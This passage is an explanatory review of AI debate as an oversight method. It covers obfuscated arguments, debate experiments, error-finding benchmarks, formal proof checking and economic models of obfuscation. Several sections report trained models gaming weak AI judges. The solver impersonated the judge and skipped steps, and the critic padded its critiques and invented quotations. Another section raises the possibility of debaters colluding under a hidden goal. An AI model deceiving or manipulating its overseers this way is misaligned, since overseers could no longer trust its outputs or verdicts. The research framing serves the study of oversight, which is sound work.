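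Li and colleagues then proved that no protocol can do much better without additional knowledge of how human judgment works. If even the best way of splitting up a claim has sensitivity ρ at each of *d* levels, reliably finding a flaw takes a number of human judgments roughly proportional to ρ^*d*. This total includes both the judgments the judge makes and those Bob has to predict while looking for the flaw. For an argument whose 1,000 steps must all be right, the total is around 1,000.

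The proof treats human judgment as a black box, so the debaters can ask what a person would say but can't examine how the person decides. Li and colleagues thought it implausible that anyone could have full access to that process, as if reading its code. An assumption weaker than full access might still allow better protocols.

### Doing without a second debater

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) objected that debate needs two equally capable AI systems, one of which is truthful. They proposed protocols in which a person checks the work of a single system. Their main method applies to robust calculations, whose results stay the same even if a small fraction of the human judgments in them are wrong.

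Robustness makes a false conclusion easier to detect. If a conclusion with 1,000 steps survives errors in up to 10% of them, it can be false only if more than 100 steps are wrong. If it is false, checking 44 steps at random would find an error about 99% of the time, even with no opponent to point it out. The system could still cheat by changing its steps to suit the checks. To prevent this, it has to commit to its steps at the start by sending a checksum, a short code calculated from the full list.

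Chen and colleagues suggested making calculations more robust by rephrasing questions or by taking the majority answer from several people. This can correct occasional errors of judgment. It would not make a proof robust when every lemma has to be true, because a majority vote on each lemma still leaves every lemma necessary.

A result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan rules out an efficient single-system method that works for all calculations that rely on human judgment. If the answer depends on every judgment being right, a person has to check them all. Doubly-efficient debate can handle such a calculation if the full argument is short enough to write out, because an honest opponent searches for the error.

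The objection about equal ability applies less to doubly-efficient debate, which works even if the dishonest system is far more powerful. The honest system must still be able to follow every step and predict human judgments accurately. Chen and colleagues' other concern, that neither system may be truthful, applies to all these debate protocols. Their guarantees describe what an honest debater can achieve, and training may not produce an honest debater.

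## Experiments on judges, debaters and error-finding

Barnes and Christiano came across obfuscated arguments while running debates between people. Members of the research team and paid contractors took part. The questions were physics problems, including ones about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string.

Barnes and Christiano needed judges who knew less than the debaters but could still follow an argument. At first, they recruited people through the online platform Positly, but many paid little attention or reasoned poorly. Barnes and Christiano then added a screening test and accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

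In the early debates, people could write whatever they liked. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, steered the discussion away from their weak points, or used ambiguous words and later chose whichever meaning suited them. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop each tactic. Debaters had to state explicit claims, and each round followed one disputed claim. A debater could cross-examine the opponent about an earlier statement. One of the opponent's teammates, who had seen the debate only up to that statement, had to answer, so the team couldn't change the statement's meaning afterwards.

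Most of these tactics make arguments harder for the judge to read, and the new rules were a reasonable response. But the rules did not make a flawed step easier to find, so obfuscated arguments still worked.

### An argument about icebergs

Barnes and Christiano drew the arguments as trees, with the main question at the top and the subquestions that support its answer below. In one dishonest tree, the top answer is "It speeds up". It rests on two subquestions that the dishonest debater answers with "yes", and each of those answers rests on further subquestions. To refute the argument, the honest debater has to find either a subquestion with a clearly wrong answer or an answer that does not follow from the ones below it. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to do this without looking at every node. At the early splits, they could not tell which half of the tree contained the mistake.

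Honest arguments were also hard to defend. The tree for the honest answer to a problem called "Three bergs" had more than 20 nodes, and only one branch had reached a claim simple enough to judge. The honest debater would probably have lost at one node for lack of a suitable Wikipedia quotation. To repair that part, the debater would have had to go back and explain all the forces on the iceberg, including gravity and the buoyancy from both water and air.

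Two other honest trees each had about 30 nodes, with less than half of the argument written out. The largest disagreement about any of their bottom-level claims was whether it was almost certain or 96% likely. A judge who knows little physics has no good way to settle that disagreement.

Barnes and Christiano thought they could build a convincing obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied, but they gave examples rather than a count of how often judges fell for one. A reader asked whether they had checked if other experts could find the flaws in the transcripts, and the reply was "Not systematically". The flaws may therefore have been hard for any expert to find, or only for the people debating. The same reply said that people may be naturally bad at making obfuscated arguments and AI systems better at it, in which case the human debates would understate the problem.

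### One adviser or two debaters

Most later experiments use AI debaters and measure how often the judge picks the right answer. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues unopposed for one answer, which may be right or wrong.

Early results were mixed. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns about a reading passage did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than consultancy when skilled human debaters could quote from a text the judge could not see. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between AI models also helped weaker judges in this setting, and more so when the debaters were more persuasive. Later that year, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on maths, coding and logic problems that the judge could see in full, and its advantage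 over consultancy shrank.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that some of the early gains came from debaters retrieving evidence, not from better checking. A quotation can solve the problem when the judge lacks a passage, but in an obfuscated argument the judge may see every step and still not know which one is wrong.

Debate can also help people who start with a mistaken view. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes an experiment with judges who held either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy on factual claims by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. After a debate, human judges were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 78.5% for AI judges that imitated people with similar backgrounds and beliefs.

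In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 507 human participants judged claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The improvement within the debate group is statistically significant, but the comparison between the groups is weaker. The groups started at different levels, and their final scores differ by only nine percentage points. Judging by the percentages, the groups had about 92 and 80 people, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

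Each debater had three turns and was told to use at most 100 words in each, to keep the judges' attention. A whole debate was about 600 words long, which gave judges little to read but left no room for a long chain of plausible steps. The experiment therefore cannot show whether such a chain would have changed the verdicts.

Even short arguments can mislead a weak judge. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small AI model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after it read the debates.

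### When a critic helps

In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, one AI model proposed a solution to a problem, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. The researchers tested five debater-judge pairs and scored the judge on how well it recognised both right and wrong solutions.

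The critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three of the pairs and made no clear difference in the other two. In those three pairs, judges approved wrong solutions less often. A critic can, for example, show that a program is wrong by giving an input on which it fails. Finding that input may take a lot of work, but the judge has to check only one case.

In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also checked much less itself once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of testing them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later added maths problems to the work and, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, wrote that success requires a judge with a minimum level of ability.

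These debaters could lengthen the exchange by rebutting each other, but removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge's score. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening position. The result is weak evidence about deliberate obfuscation, because the researchers had not trained the debaters to win.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated the effect of training by generating many solutions and favouring those that a weak judge rated highest. On programming problems, this made the chosen solutions less accurate when there was no critic. Adding a critic prevented this loss of accuracy, and adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further.

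The group also tested whether debate helped only because it used more text, by giving the model that wrote the solutions a thinking budget as long as the longest debate. Debate still did better on programming problems and visual puzzles, but extra thinking did better on formal proofs. The experiment covered only 28 questions, so these differences between subjects are tentative.

To save money, Arcadia Alignment turned off the critics' private reasoning in this experiment. A critic would often announce a flaw, realise it was not one, and try another before finding a real mistake. By then, the judge had good reason to distrust it. This illustrates the locating cost, because an honest debater who has to search for a flaw in front of the judge can lose credibility even if the search succeeds.

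### Training debaters to win

Most of these experiments did not train the debaters. An exception is *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), in which training debaters on reading questions made the judge more accurate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a more capable model on competition maths and tracked how it learned to exploit a weaker judge.

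In the simplest version, Alice solved a problem and received a reward if the judge thought her answer was right. She soon learned to fool the judge. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of her solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or another participant. She also skipped steps and used authoritative language. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Since Alice could get the judge to check less, she did not need to make her solutions harder to check.

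In the debate version, a second player, Bob, criticised Alice's solution and received a reward if the judge rejected it. The same model played both Alice and Bob. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob. Training with the correct answers instead of a judge reached 77.3%. Accuracy in the debate version also stayed near its peak instead of declining. This stability may matter more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because developers who have no answer key would not know when to stop training.

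The debate version worked only because Kenton and colleagues limited the length of Bob's critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, Bob wrote much longer critiques and won on almost every problem, so the judge was rejecting correct solutions as well as wrong ones. This is the clearest evidence from these experiments that a debater can change verdicts by writing more.

The long critiques exploited the judge's bias towards longer text. The judge could have been impressed by their length without struggling to find a flaw, so they were not necessarily obfuscated arguments. Kenton and colleagues concluded that debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

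They tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. At 150 words, Bob used more bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debate, although Alice's accuracy remained stable. The drawback of a strict limit is that an honest critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob then invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the question. Letting Alice reply made the weakened judge more reliable, although she too resorted to capital letters and accusations. A reply did not help the stronger judge.

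In a separate test, Bob received the correct verdicts during training. He learned to recognise wrong solutions accurately, but made slow progress when his reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. Recognising that an argument is wrong is therefore not enough to win a debate about it.

### Finding the first wrong step

Some benchmarks measure more directly how well AI models locate mistakes. ProcessBench, released in 2024, tests whether a model can identify the first wrong step in a maths solution or report that there is none. Most of its questions have a single final answer, and many are fairly easy.

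In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a harder test from 80 recent competition problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. Three leading models of the time wrote the solutions, and mathematicians marked every step. One specialised checking model scored 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on the new test.

Marking the 200 solutions took more than 500 hours, or about two and a half hours each, including several rounds of review. The solutions averaged only about nine steps, and the mathematicians had the official answers.

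Pandit and colleagues also measured how well models could tell whether a solution contained any error. The table compares these scores with the scores for finding the first error. Each score is out of 100 and is high only if a model does well on both flawed and correct solutions.

| Model | Detecting any error | Finding the first error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 81.9 | 60.0 |
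| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |

The models were much better at recognising a flawed solution than at finding its first error. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument has the same difficulty. Some of the gap is unavoidable because identifying the exact step is a stricter test than giving a yes-or-no answer. The researchers also used different instructions for the two tasks, which accounts for some of the gap. Weaker models did badly mainly because they marked almost every step as correct.

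These scores come from 2025 models, and newer ones would probably do much better. The benchmark also provides little evidence about the effect of length. Mistakes usually appeared after the first few steps, but a nine-step solution is far shorter than the arguments that worry debate researchers.

Small error rates matter much more in long arguments. A checker that wrongly objects to 1% of correct steps, independently of one another, would raise at least one false alarm in about 9% of correct nine-step solutions, but in almost every correct argument of 1,000 steps. In addition, the mistakes in Hard2Verify arose naturally, whereas a dishonest debater could choose steps whose flaws are unusually hard to see.

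More recent models can find real mistakes in published mathematics without translating it into a formal language. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, described using AI to check a few dozen papers. The AI reported a mistake in five of them, and all five were real. One was in the proof of a theorem that Castillo-Ramirez had co-written. This is encouraging evidence about false alarms, but it doesn't show how many mistakes the AI missed.

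### Errors in a 15,000-page proof

A much larger search for errors, in October 2026, covered the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to rewrite it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The work took 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of code, almost 2,900 for each page of the original.

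Most of the problems the agents found were minor, such as typing errors, mistakes in tables and missing conditions. Axiom also counted 34 noteworthy deviations from the published proof. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, a key claim in a 1986 argument for this theorem was false. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) notes that the theorem is true, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, proves it by a different route.

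Mathematicians had relied on the theorem for decades, so the flaw was evidently hard for human readers to find. Lean makes such flaws easier to find because it accepts a step only with a complete proof. The people or agents translating the argument get stuck at a false claim and have to investigate it, so they don't need to guess beforehand which part is suspicious. Translation takes a lot of work, but AI agents can now do most of it, and a computer does the checking.

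Formal checking can even remove the need to locate the false step. In the RSA-2048 example, the dishonest debater would have to prove both claims in Lean. The debater could not prove the false one, so the judge could reject the argument without anyone finding out where the factors lie.

Checking an argument in Lean works only if people can state the claims precisely and agree on what counts as a proof. Lean cannot check whether a Wikipedia quotation supports a statement about icebergs, or whether the assumptions of a social science study are reasonable. Someone could add the doubtful claims as assumptions, but Lean would then check only what follows from them. The project also did not test how well the agents would handle an author who wanted to hide a mistake in an informal argument, because the mathematicians who wrote the original proof were trying to get it right.

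### Missing tests of trained obfuscation

None of these experiments trained debaters over a long period to exploit the effort a judge needs to read an argument, check it and locate a flaw. Kenton and colleagues came closest, but they set word limits to stop Bob from winning by writing more. Alice's first solution had no such limit, but the tricks they reported from her were mainly skipped steps and impersonation, rather than long arguments with a hidden flaw.

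Maths problems with a known answer also gave her less reason to obfuscate. The judge had to rule on the final answer, not on every step, and could solve about two thirds of the problems alone. A judge who can work out the answer does not need to find the flaw in an argument for a different one. The judge could not take this shortcut on questions far beyond their ability.

Arcadia Alignment's method cannot replace long training either. It selects from arguments a model already produces, so it can miss a strategy that the model would discover only after many rounds of practice. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, did train language models in prover-estimator debate, the protocol meant to protect an honest debater from obfuscation. They used long reading tasks with checkable answers and reported problems with the debaters' incentives, even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

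A more direct test would reward a debater for defending false answers with arguments of different lengths, and train its opponent for the same amount of time. Researchers could record the judge's verdicts, how much work the judge did, and whether the opponent or an independent expert could find the wrong step. Keeping the number of flaws fixed as length varies would separate the effect of flaws being harder to find from any preference the judge has for longer text.

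## Whether a judge's verification cost is the same lever

Nobody has trained debaters for long to exploit a judge's limited effort, so the market models are one of the few guides to what such debaters might do. The models help only if making an argument harder to verify works like making a price harder to learn. The parallels below between buyers and judges are analogies unless a source is named.

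Some researchers have come close to making the comparison. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a list of research questions from the UK's AI Security Institute, includes the questions of how an AI system's best strategy for revealing information would affect debate and whether other models of limited reasoning would change the outcome. The economics it recommends covers persuasion, disclosure and delegation, not search costs. In economics, *Strategic Obfuscation* (Linhares and Monte, 2025) mentions both sellers who hide the cost of printer ink and lawyers who bury the other party in irrelevant documents.

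### How a judge resembles a buyer

In Ellison and Wolitzky's first model, each extra minute of shopping is more burdensome than the last, so a long first visit makes a second less attractive. A judge's attention may work the same way. Suppose reading for *t* minutes takes *t* + *t*²/100 units of effort. If the first debater's argument takes 10 minutes to read, a 10-minute reply requires another 13 units. If the first argument takes 40 minutes, the same reply requires 19. A judge who expects the reply to be worth 15 units of effort would read it after the short argument but skip it after the long one.

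This requires a judge who is free to stop. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) uses an AI judge that decides after each round whether to hear more, with instructions to finish in as few rounds as possible without losing much accuracy. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes how a dishonest debater could exploit such a judge by making plausible claims that take a long time to refute, until the judge "runs out of patience" and goes with a first impression.

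Ellison and Wolitzky's signal-jamming model also has a parallel in debate. In the model, a buyer whose first visit to a seller was slow expects visits to other sellers to be slow. Similarly, a judge who has struggled through a tangled argument about a tax treaty may decide that the question is hopeless and ignore a reply that would have taken two minutes to read.

A judge who gives up and guesses resembles a confused buyer in Carlin's model. Suppose the judge guesses with probability *q* and otherwise rules correctly. A false answer then wins with probability *q*/2, so an argument that raises *q* from 20% to 40% raises the false answer's chance of winning from 10% to 20%.

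These parallels are incomplete because a buyer who stops searching buys from the seller they are visiting, while a judge who stops reading still has to pick a side and may count the complexity against the debater who introduced it. Whether complexity helps that debater depends largely on which way the judge leans when in doubt.

The model in *Complicating to Persuade?* (Perez-Richet and Prady, 2012) is probably the closest that economists have come to modeling a judge checking an argument. A sender knows whether a product is good or bad and chooses how complicated to make a report on it. A certifier sees how complicated the report is, decides how thoroughly to understand it, forms an imperfect impression of the product, and approves or rejects it. A more complex report takes more effort to understand, which includes both reading and checking it. Perez-Richet and Prady had in mind academic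 peer review and the agencies that rated complex securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

In this model, senders can benefit from extra complexity only if the certifier leans towards approval. Suppose 70% of products are good, and approving a bad product is as harmful as rejecting a good one. A certifier who understands little of a report will approve anything that doesn't look clearly bad. Senders may therefore complicate their reports, even those with good products, because they too benefit from a less demanding certifier. If only 30% of products are good, a certifier who understands little will mostly reject, so senders simplify their reports.

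Linhares and Monte's model can be used to quantify how a judge's initial leaning affects whether they investigate. In the model, a seller sets the unit cost of information, λ, and the buyer's cost of learning is λ times the reduction in their uncertainty, measured as Shannon entropy with natural logarithms. For a judge who values a right verdict at 1 and a wrong one at 0, the same formula gives a point at which investigating is no longer worthwhile. A judge who starts out 80% sure of one answer rules for it without investigating once λ reaches about 0.72.

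A judge who starts out undecided never stops checking completely, because even a faint clue can break a tie. Linhares and Monte proved that a seller cannot completely confuse a buyer in this position. But faint clues help little. By the same calculation, the undecided judge is right 73% of the time when λ is 1 and only 55% of the time when it is 5.

### Where the analogy fails

The certifier and the buyer in these two models work alone, like a judge with a single adviser. A debate judge has help from an opponent who wins by exposing mistakes. Carlin's model and Ellison and Wolitzky's have no such opponent, because a seller chooses its own price and its own complexity or delay but cannot tell buyers what a rival is hiding.

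An opponent who knows where the mistake is can offset a high reading cost by keeping the reply short. In the example above, the first argument has to last more than 20 minutes to put the judge off a 10-minute reply, and more than five hours to put the judge off a two-minute one.

*Debate is efficient with your time*, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, describes an extreme case of this. If Alice doubles the number of steps in her calculation and Bob knows which step is faulty, the judge has to read only one more bit, because Bob needs one more bit to give the step's location.

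An obfuscated argument works because Bob doesn't know which step is false. Alice could defend the earlier false claim that the number RSA-2048 is prime by listing every possible factor from 2 up to the number's square root and stating that each one does not divide RSA-2048. Each line is easy to read, and a computer can check it with one division. Exactly one line is false. The list has about 10^308 lines, though in a recursive debate Alice doesn't have to write them out. No known method would let Bob find the false line in a reasonable time.

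Making these lines simpler to read would achieve nothing, and neither would a more patient judge.

The table shows how the costs in debate correspond to those in markets.

| Cost in debate | Who pays it | Nearest market counterpart | What a capable opponent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | The judge | Sitting through a long visit or a long list of fees | Restate the disputed point briefly |
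| Checking | The judge | Working out the total of one offer | Dispute a step that is quick to check |
| Locating | The opponent, then the judge if the opponent fails | None in these models | Name the wrong step, if the opponent can find it |

The work of finding a flawed step therefore falls first on the opposing debater, not on the judge. According to UK AISI's alignment team, the obfuscated arguments problem shows that being honest can be intractably harder than deceiving in some debate games. In the market models, by contrast, a seller with a low price can compete without first solving a hard problem.

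A debater who makes an argument harder to read or check is using much the same strategy as a seller who raises buyers' search costs, though the opposing debater weakens its effect. Making a flaw harder to locate is a different strategy.

### Who gains from confusion

The payoffs also differ. In Carlin's model, confusion lets all the sellers profit at the buyers' expense. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define debate as a zero-sum game, so confusion can't benefit both debaters. If the judge is confused in 40% of debates and guesses in those, the dishonest debater wins 20% of all debates, which the honest one would otherwise have won.

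Only the debater who would lose under a clear judgment gains from confusion. That is usually the dishonest one, but a judge can also understand an honest argument and still reject it because of a mistaken belief. An honest debater facing such a judge would be better off if the judge guessed.

The debate is zero-sum only if the debaters care about nothing except winning. Two debaters who shared a hidden goal of the kind Holland and colleagues studied could both prefer an unclear debate.

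A seller in Carlin's model can also stop benefiting from confusion by cutting its price below the cutoff, where it gains from buyers who understand prices. A debater who has to defend a false answer has no such option. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* instructed debaters to treat winning as their main objective and forbade them to concede. Under rules like these, the debater with the false answer benefits from confusion in every debate.

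If debaters can choose their answers, a true answer corresponds to a low price. If the judge is confused with probability *q* and guesses when confused, a true answer wins with probability 1 − *q*/2 and a false one with probability *q*/2. The advantage of telling the truth is therefore 1 − *q*, which falls from 1 to 0.6 as *q* rises from zero to 40%. Honest answers still win more often, but the training signal is weaker.

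That calculation assumes a confused judge is equally likely to pick either side. A judge impressed by complicated arguments would be more dangerous. If confused judges sided with the obfuscating debater 80% of the time, a false answer would win more often than a true one once *q* passed 62.5%.

### Helping the judge

Suppose developers give judges a tool that halves the time it takes to read an argument. If debaters behaved like the sellers in Ellison and Wolitzky's first model, who add back the time that buyers save, they would write twice as much. In Chioveanu's model, educating buyers lowers prices without making them simpler. If debate worked like that, judges would do better, but arguments would stay as complicated as before.

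Chioveanu's prediction should carry over if the rules limit the length of arguments. A debater who would lose a clear debate does best when confusion is highest, however good the judge is, so it will already be writing up to the limit. The tool then helps the judge, and the debater can't respond by writing more. If the tool cuts the probability of confusion from 40% to 20%, the judge's accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, even though the arguments themselves show no improvement.

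Without a limit on length, Ellison and Wolitzky's prediction is the better guide. An AI system needs very little compute to write another page, which fits their assumption that firms can add delay for free. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary training runs, critics wrote much longer critiques without a length limit.

Even then, the extra length would probably not cancel the whole benefit of the tool. In Ellison and Wolitzky's model, buyers don't leave a seller largely because they expect a long delay at the next one too, whereas an honest opponent in a debate has a strong incentive to keep the next argument short.

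Other models of communication give different predictions. *When competence hurts* (2017) predicts that a more competent receiver can end up with less information than a slightly less competent one. In its model, a message may be unclear because its subject is complicated, so the receiver cannot treat a lack of clarity as bad news. The sender takes advantage of this by being as unclear as possible. But the model has only one sender, and an opponent in a debate could supply what the sender left out.

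Evidence on making checking easier is more encouraging. Zhou, in *Essays in Strategic Communication and Information Design*, studied senders who announce a plan for what they will reveal but may not stick to it. In both theory and experiments, making their messages easier to verify improved communication a lot when the plan was not very binding, and only a little when it was. Debaters don't usually commit to a plan, so easier checking may help their judges considerably. But the receivers in the experiments responded less strongly than the theory predicted.

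Changing what the judge does when in doubt can also help. Linhares and Monte give the example of a replacement policy that protects buyers who get a bad product. Removing the policy makes buyers more cautious, which can lead the seller to provide clear information because obfuscation no longer produces sales. Perez-Richet and Prady similarly find that senders simplify when the certifier leans towards rejection.

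A judge could apply this by rejecting anything that remains unclear. This rule would suit a debate in which one system proposes work and another criticises it, provided that rejecting good work does little harm. But it would also give the critic a reason to make good work look unclear. In a debate between two opposite answers, the judge cannot reject both, because rejecting one means accepting the other. If the judge favours one answer when confused, that answer's defender has a reason to make the debate confusing.

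None of this settles what happens to the cost of finding a flawed step. Ellison and Wolitzky's result and Chioveanu's both concern obstacles that a buyer can overcome with enough time. Suppose a 1,000-step argument has one flaw, and the opponent cannot find it. Checking 20 random steps instead of 10 raises the judge's chance of finding the flaw only from 1% to 2%. The dishonest debater could bring that chance back to 1% by spreading the argument over 2,000 steps.

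This looks like the offsetting in Ellison and Wolitzky's model, but it would hardly matter if the opponent could find the flaw. Spending on a better opponent might therefore achieve more than spending on help for the judge, unless no opponent can solve the problem, as with factoring RSA-2048. In that case, developers would need a different kind of argument, such as one that still holds if a few steps are wrong.

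*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) describes a way to judge a debate by estimating how much evidence each side has, rather than by looking for a flaw. In its example, a politician asks two economists with opposing views for historical examples and verifies that each of the eight they submit supports the side it was submitted for. The rules let the politician estimate how many examples each economist had to choose from, which helps identify who is right because the correct side will generally have more. This could work for questions with a lot of separate evidence that the judge can verify, but it would not help with a proof that fails at a single step.

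### An experiment that varies the three costs

Researchers could test these ideas by changing one cost at a time. Judges might rule on 20-step arguments that a company's accounts are correct, with a folder of invoices to check them against. Half the arguments would be sound and half would contain one planted error, so a judge could not do well by rejecting everything. An opponent would always claim there was an error.

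To make each step harder to read, the researchers would write it as a long paragraph instead of a plain sentence, without changing what it claims. To make each step harder to check, they would have it depend on five invoices instead of one. To make the faulty step harder to find, they would tell the opponent only that the final total was wrong, instead of naming the step, and allow no time to search. The number of steps and errors would stay the same throughout.

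*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains why debate experiments are hard to design. Researchers want to know how people will supervise AI systems far more capable than themselves, so they have to imitate that gap by using a weaker AI model as the judge or by hiding information from the judge. Hiding information has the advantage of leaving the judge's reasoning ability intact. In the accounts experiment, the researchers would hide the error's location from the opponent rather than from the judge, so they could study the effect of an obfuscated argument without needing a debater skilled enough to write one.

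Suppose a twenty-step argument contains one error, and a judge has time to check ten steps if they are written plainly or five if they are long-winded. If the opponent can't point out the error, the judge finds it 50% of the time with plain writing and 25% with long-winded writing. If the opponent points it out, the judge should find it nearly every time in either style. But if verification cost works just like search cost in the market models, where no rival helps the buyer, long-winded writing should lower the judge's chance of finding the error by about as much whether or not the opponent can point it out.

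The experiment need not be very large to tell these predictions apart. With one invoice per step, about 70 flawed arguments for each combination of writing style and opponent's knowledge would give about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, if each verdict came from a different judge.

The researchers should also let judges stop whenever they like, and ask them for their opinion before they start. Judges who give up might guess, keep their original opinion, or rule against whoever wrote the confusing argument. Carlin's model assumes that they guess. If they keep their original opinion, Linhares and Monte's model is a better description, and judges who start undecided should read longer than those who already lean one way. If they rule against the confusing debater, obfuscation may not help that debater at all.

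A second round could test how debaters respond to a better judge. The researchers would give half of the judges a tool that accurately summarises each step, and let debaters practise against judges with or without it. Only some debaters would have a word limit. If the market models also apply to the effort of reading an argument, the tool should make arguments longer only when there is no limit, and should improve the judges' accuracy more when there is one.

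## Whether adding debaters makes it worse

The market models give different answers on whether more sellers means more obfuscation. Neither answer carries over directly to debate, because an extra debater could have to defend another wrong answer, be free to choose an answer, or only criticise someone else's argument. No one seems to have worked out these cases for obfuscation in debate, so the calculations below use invented numbers and are illustrations.

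### More advocates of wrong answers

Suppose each of *N* debaters has to defend a different answer, and only one answer is true. A clear-headed judge picks the true one and a confused judge picks at random. If the judge is confused with probability *c*, the truth wins with probability

1 − c(N − 1)/N

With *c* at 40%, the truth wins 80% of the time against one false answer, 70% against three and 64% against nine. Its win rate never falls below 60%, because a clear-headed judge is always right.

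Some of this drop comes from having more answers to choose from. Even without a debate, a judge choosing among ten plausible answers would guess wrong more often than one choosing between two. Extra debaters do harm if they make the judge take seriously an answer the judge would otherwise have ignored, or if they make the whole debate more confusing.

Adding debaters would probably make a debate more confusing. With ten debaters instead of two, the 600-word debates in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* would run to 3,000 words.

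Adding debaters also means that more of the words come from debaters who gain from confusion. Unlike a seller in Carlin's model, a debater assigned a false answer prefers confusion whether it has one rival or nine. Suppose the confused share, *c*, rises in proportion to the fraction of debaters who obfuscate, and would reach 80% if they all did. With two debaters, one obfuscates and *c* is 40%. With ten, nine obfuscate and *c* is 72%, so the truth's chance of winning falls from 80% to about 35%. It falls because more debaters are defending false answers, even though none has changed strategy.

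On the other hand, each liar gets only a small share of the benefit from the confusion it creates. Raising *c* by ten percentage points raises a liar's chance of winning by five points against one rival, but by only one point against nine. If obfuscation takes effort, liars face the same collective action problem as sellers who all want search to be slower. Liars also gain by refuting one another, because a confused judge who has ruled out one false answer picks among the remaining answers. If they refuted all but one of the false answers, the judge would again be choosing between the truth and a single false answer.

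Extra debaters can also supply the right answer to an open question when the first two are both wrong. If each debater independently has a 30% chance of finding the true answer, two debaters both miss it 49% of the time, and ten all miss it about 3%.

### Why rivalry can rescue a buyer

When Beckett increased the number of sellers from two to four, buyers facing sixteen-part prices made nearly twice as many mistakes but paid less than half as much. Sellers still competed on price because enough buyers could find the cheapest offer, and the lower prices also helped buyers who chose badly.

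A buyer's mistake costs only the difference between two prices, which competition can shrink. Adding debaters doesn't similarly reduce the harm from a judge's mistake. If the question is whether a drug is safe, a wrong verdict does the same damage with ten debaters as with two.

Rivalry might still help where some wrong answers are much worse than others. Suppose the debaters are estimating the cost of a bridge that will cost $100 million. A judge who accepts $110 million makes a much smaller mistake than one who accepts $300 million. Kalayci's buyers, though confused, usually rejected very bad offers. If confused judges also tend to reject wild estimates, debaters who can choose their own figures have a reason to move closer to the true cost.

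### Debaters who choose their answers

Suppose *N* debaters all give the true answer and share a prize of 1, so each earns 1/*N*. One of them considers switching to a false answer with an obfuscated argument that confuses the judge with probability *c*. If a confused judge picks evenly between the two answers, the switcher wins the whole prize with probability *c*/2. Switching therefore pays when

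c/2 > 1/N

With *c* at 20%, this takes more than ten debaters. With *c* at 40%, it takes more than five.

The number of rivals matters here, as it does for Carlin's sellers. An honest debater with many honest rivals gets only a small share of the prize, so a small chance of winning all of it becomes more attractive.

The damage has a limit, though. Suppose there are twenty debaters and *c* stays at 20% however many of them obfuscate. The first liar has a 10% chance of winning, twice what each debater had when all were honest. Two liars with different false answers would each win 6.7% of the time, and three would each win 5%. A fourth would win only 4% of the time, less than the 5% of the prize each honest debater expects, so the switching stops at three liars and the truth still wins 85% of the time.

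The result depends on how the judge guesses. If a confused judge picks at random among the debaters instead of among the answers, a lone liar wins with probability *c*/*N*, which is less than 1/*N*, so a debater never gains by switching to a lie, however many debaters there are. But this way of guessing favors the answer that most debaters give, which is dangerous if most of them have made the same mistake.

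Giving the full prize to every debater with the winning answer, instead of splitting it among them, can also remove the temptation to lie. Honest debaters would then earn 1 each when they all agreed, while a debater who switched to a lie would still earn only *c*/2. But this rule would protect a false consensus just as well. If everyone gave the same wrong answer, each would receive the full prize, and anyone who switched to the truth would risk losing it if the judge was confused. If debaters shared the prize instead, a lone truth-teller would win all of it with probability 1 − *c*/2, or 90% in the example.

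### More critics of one argument

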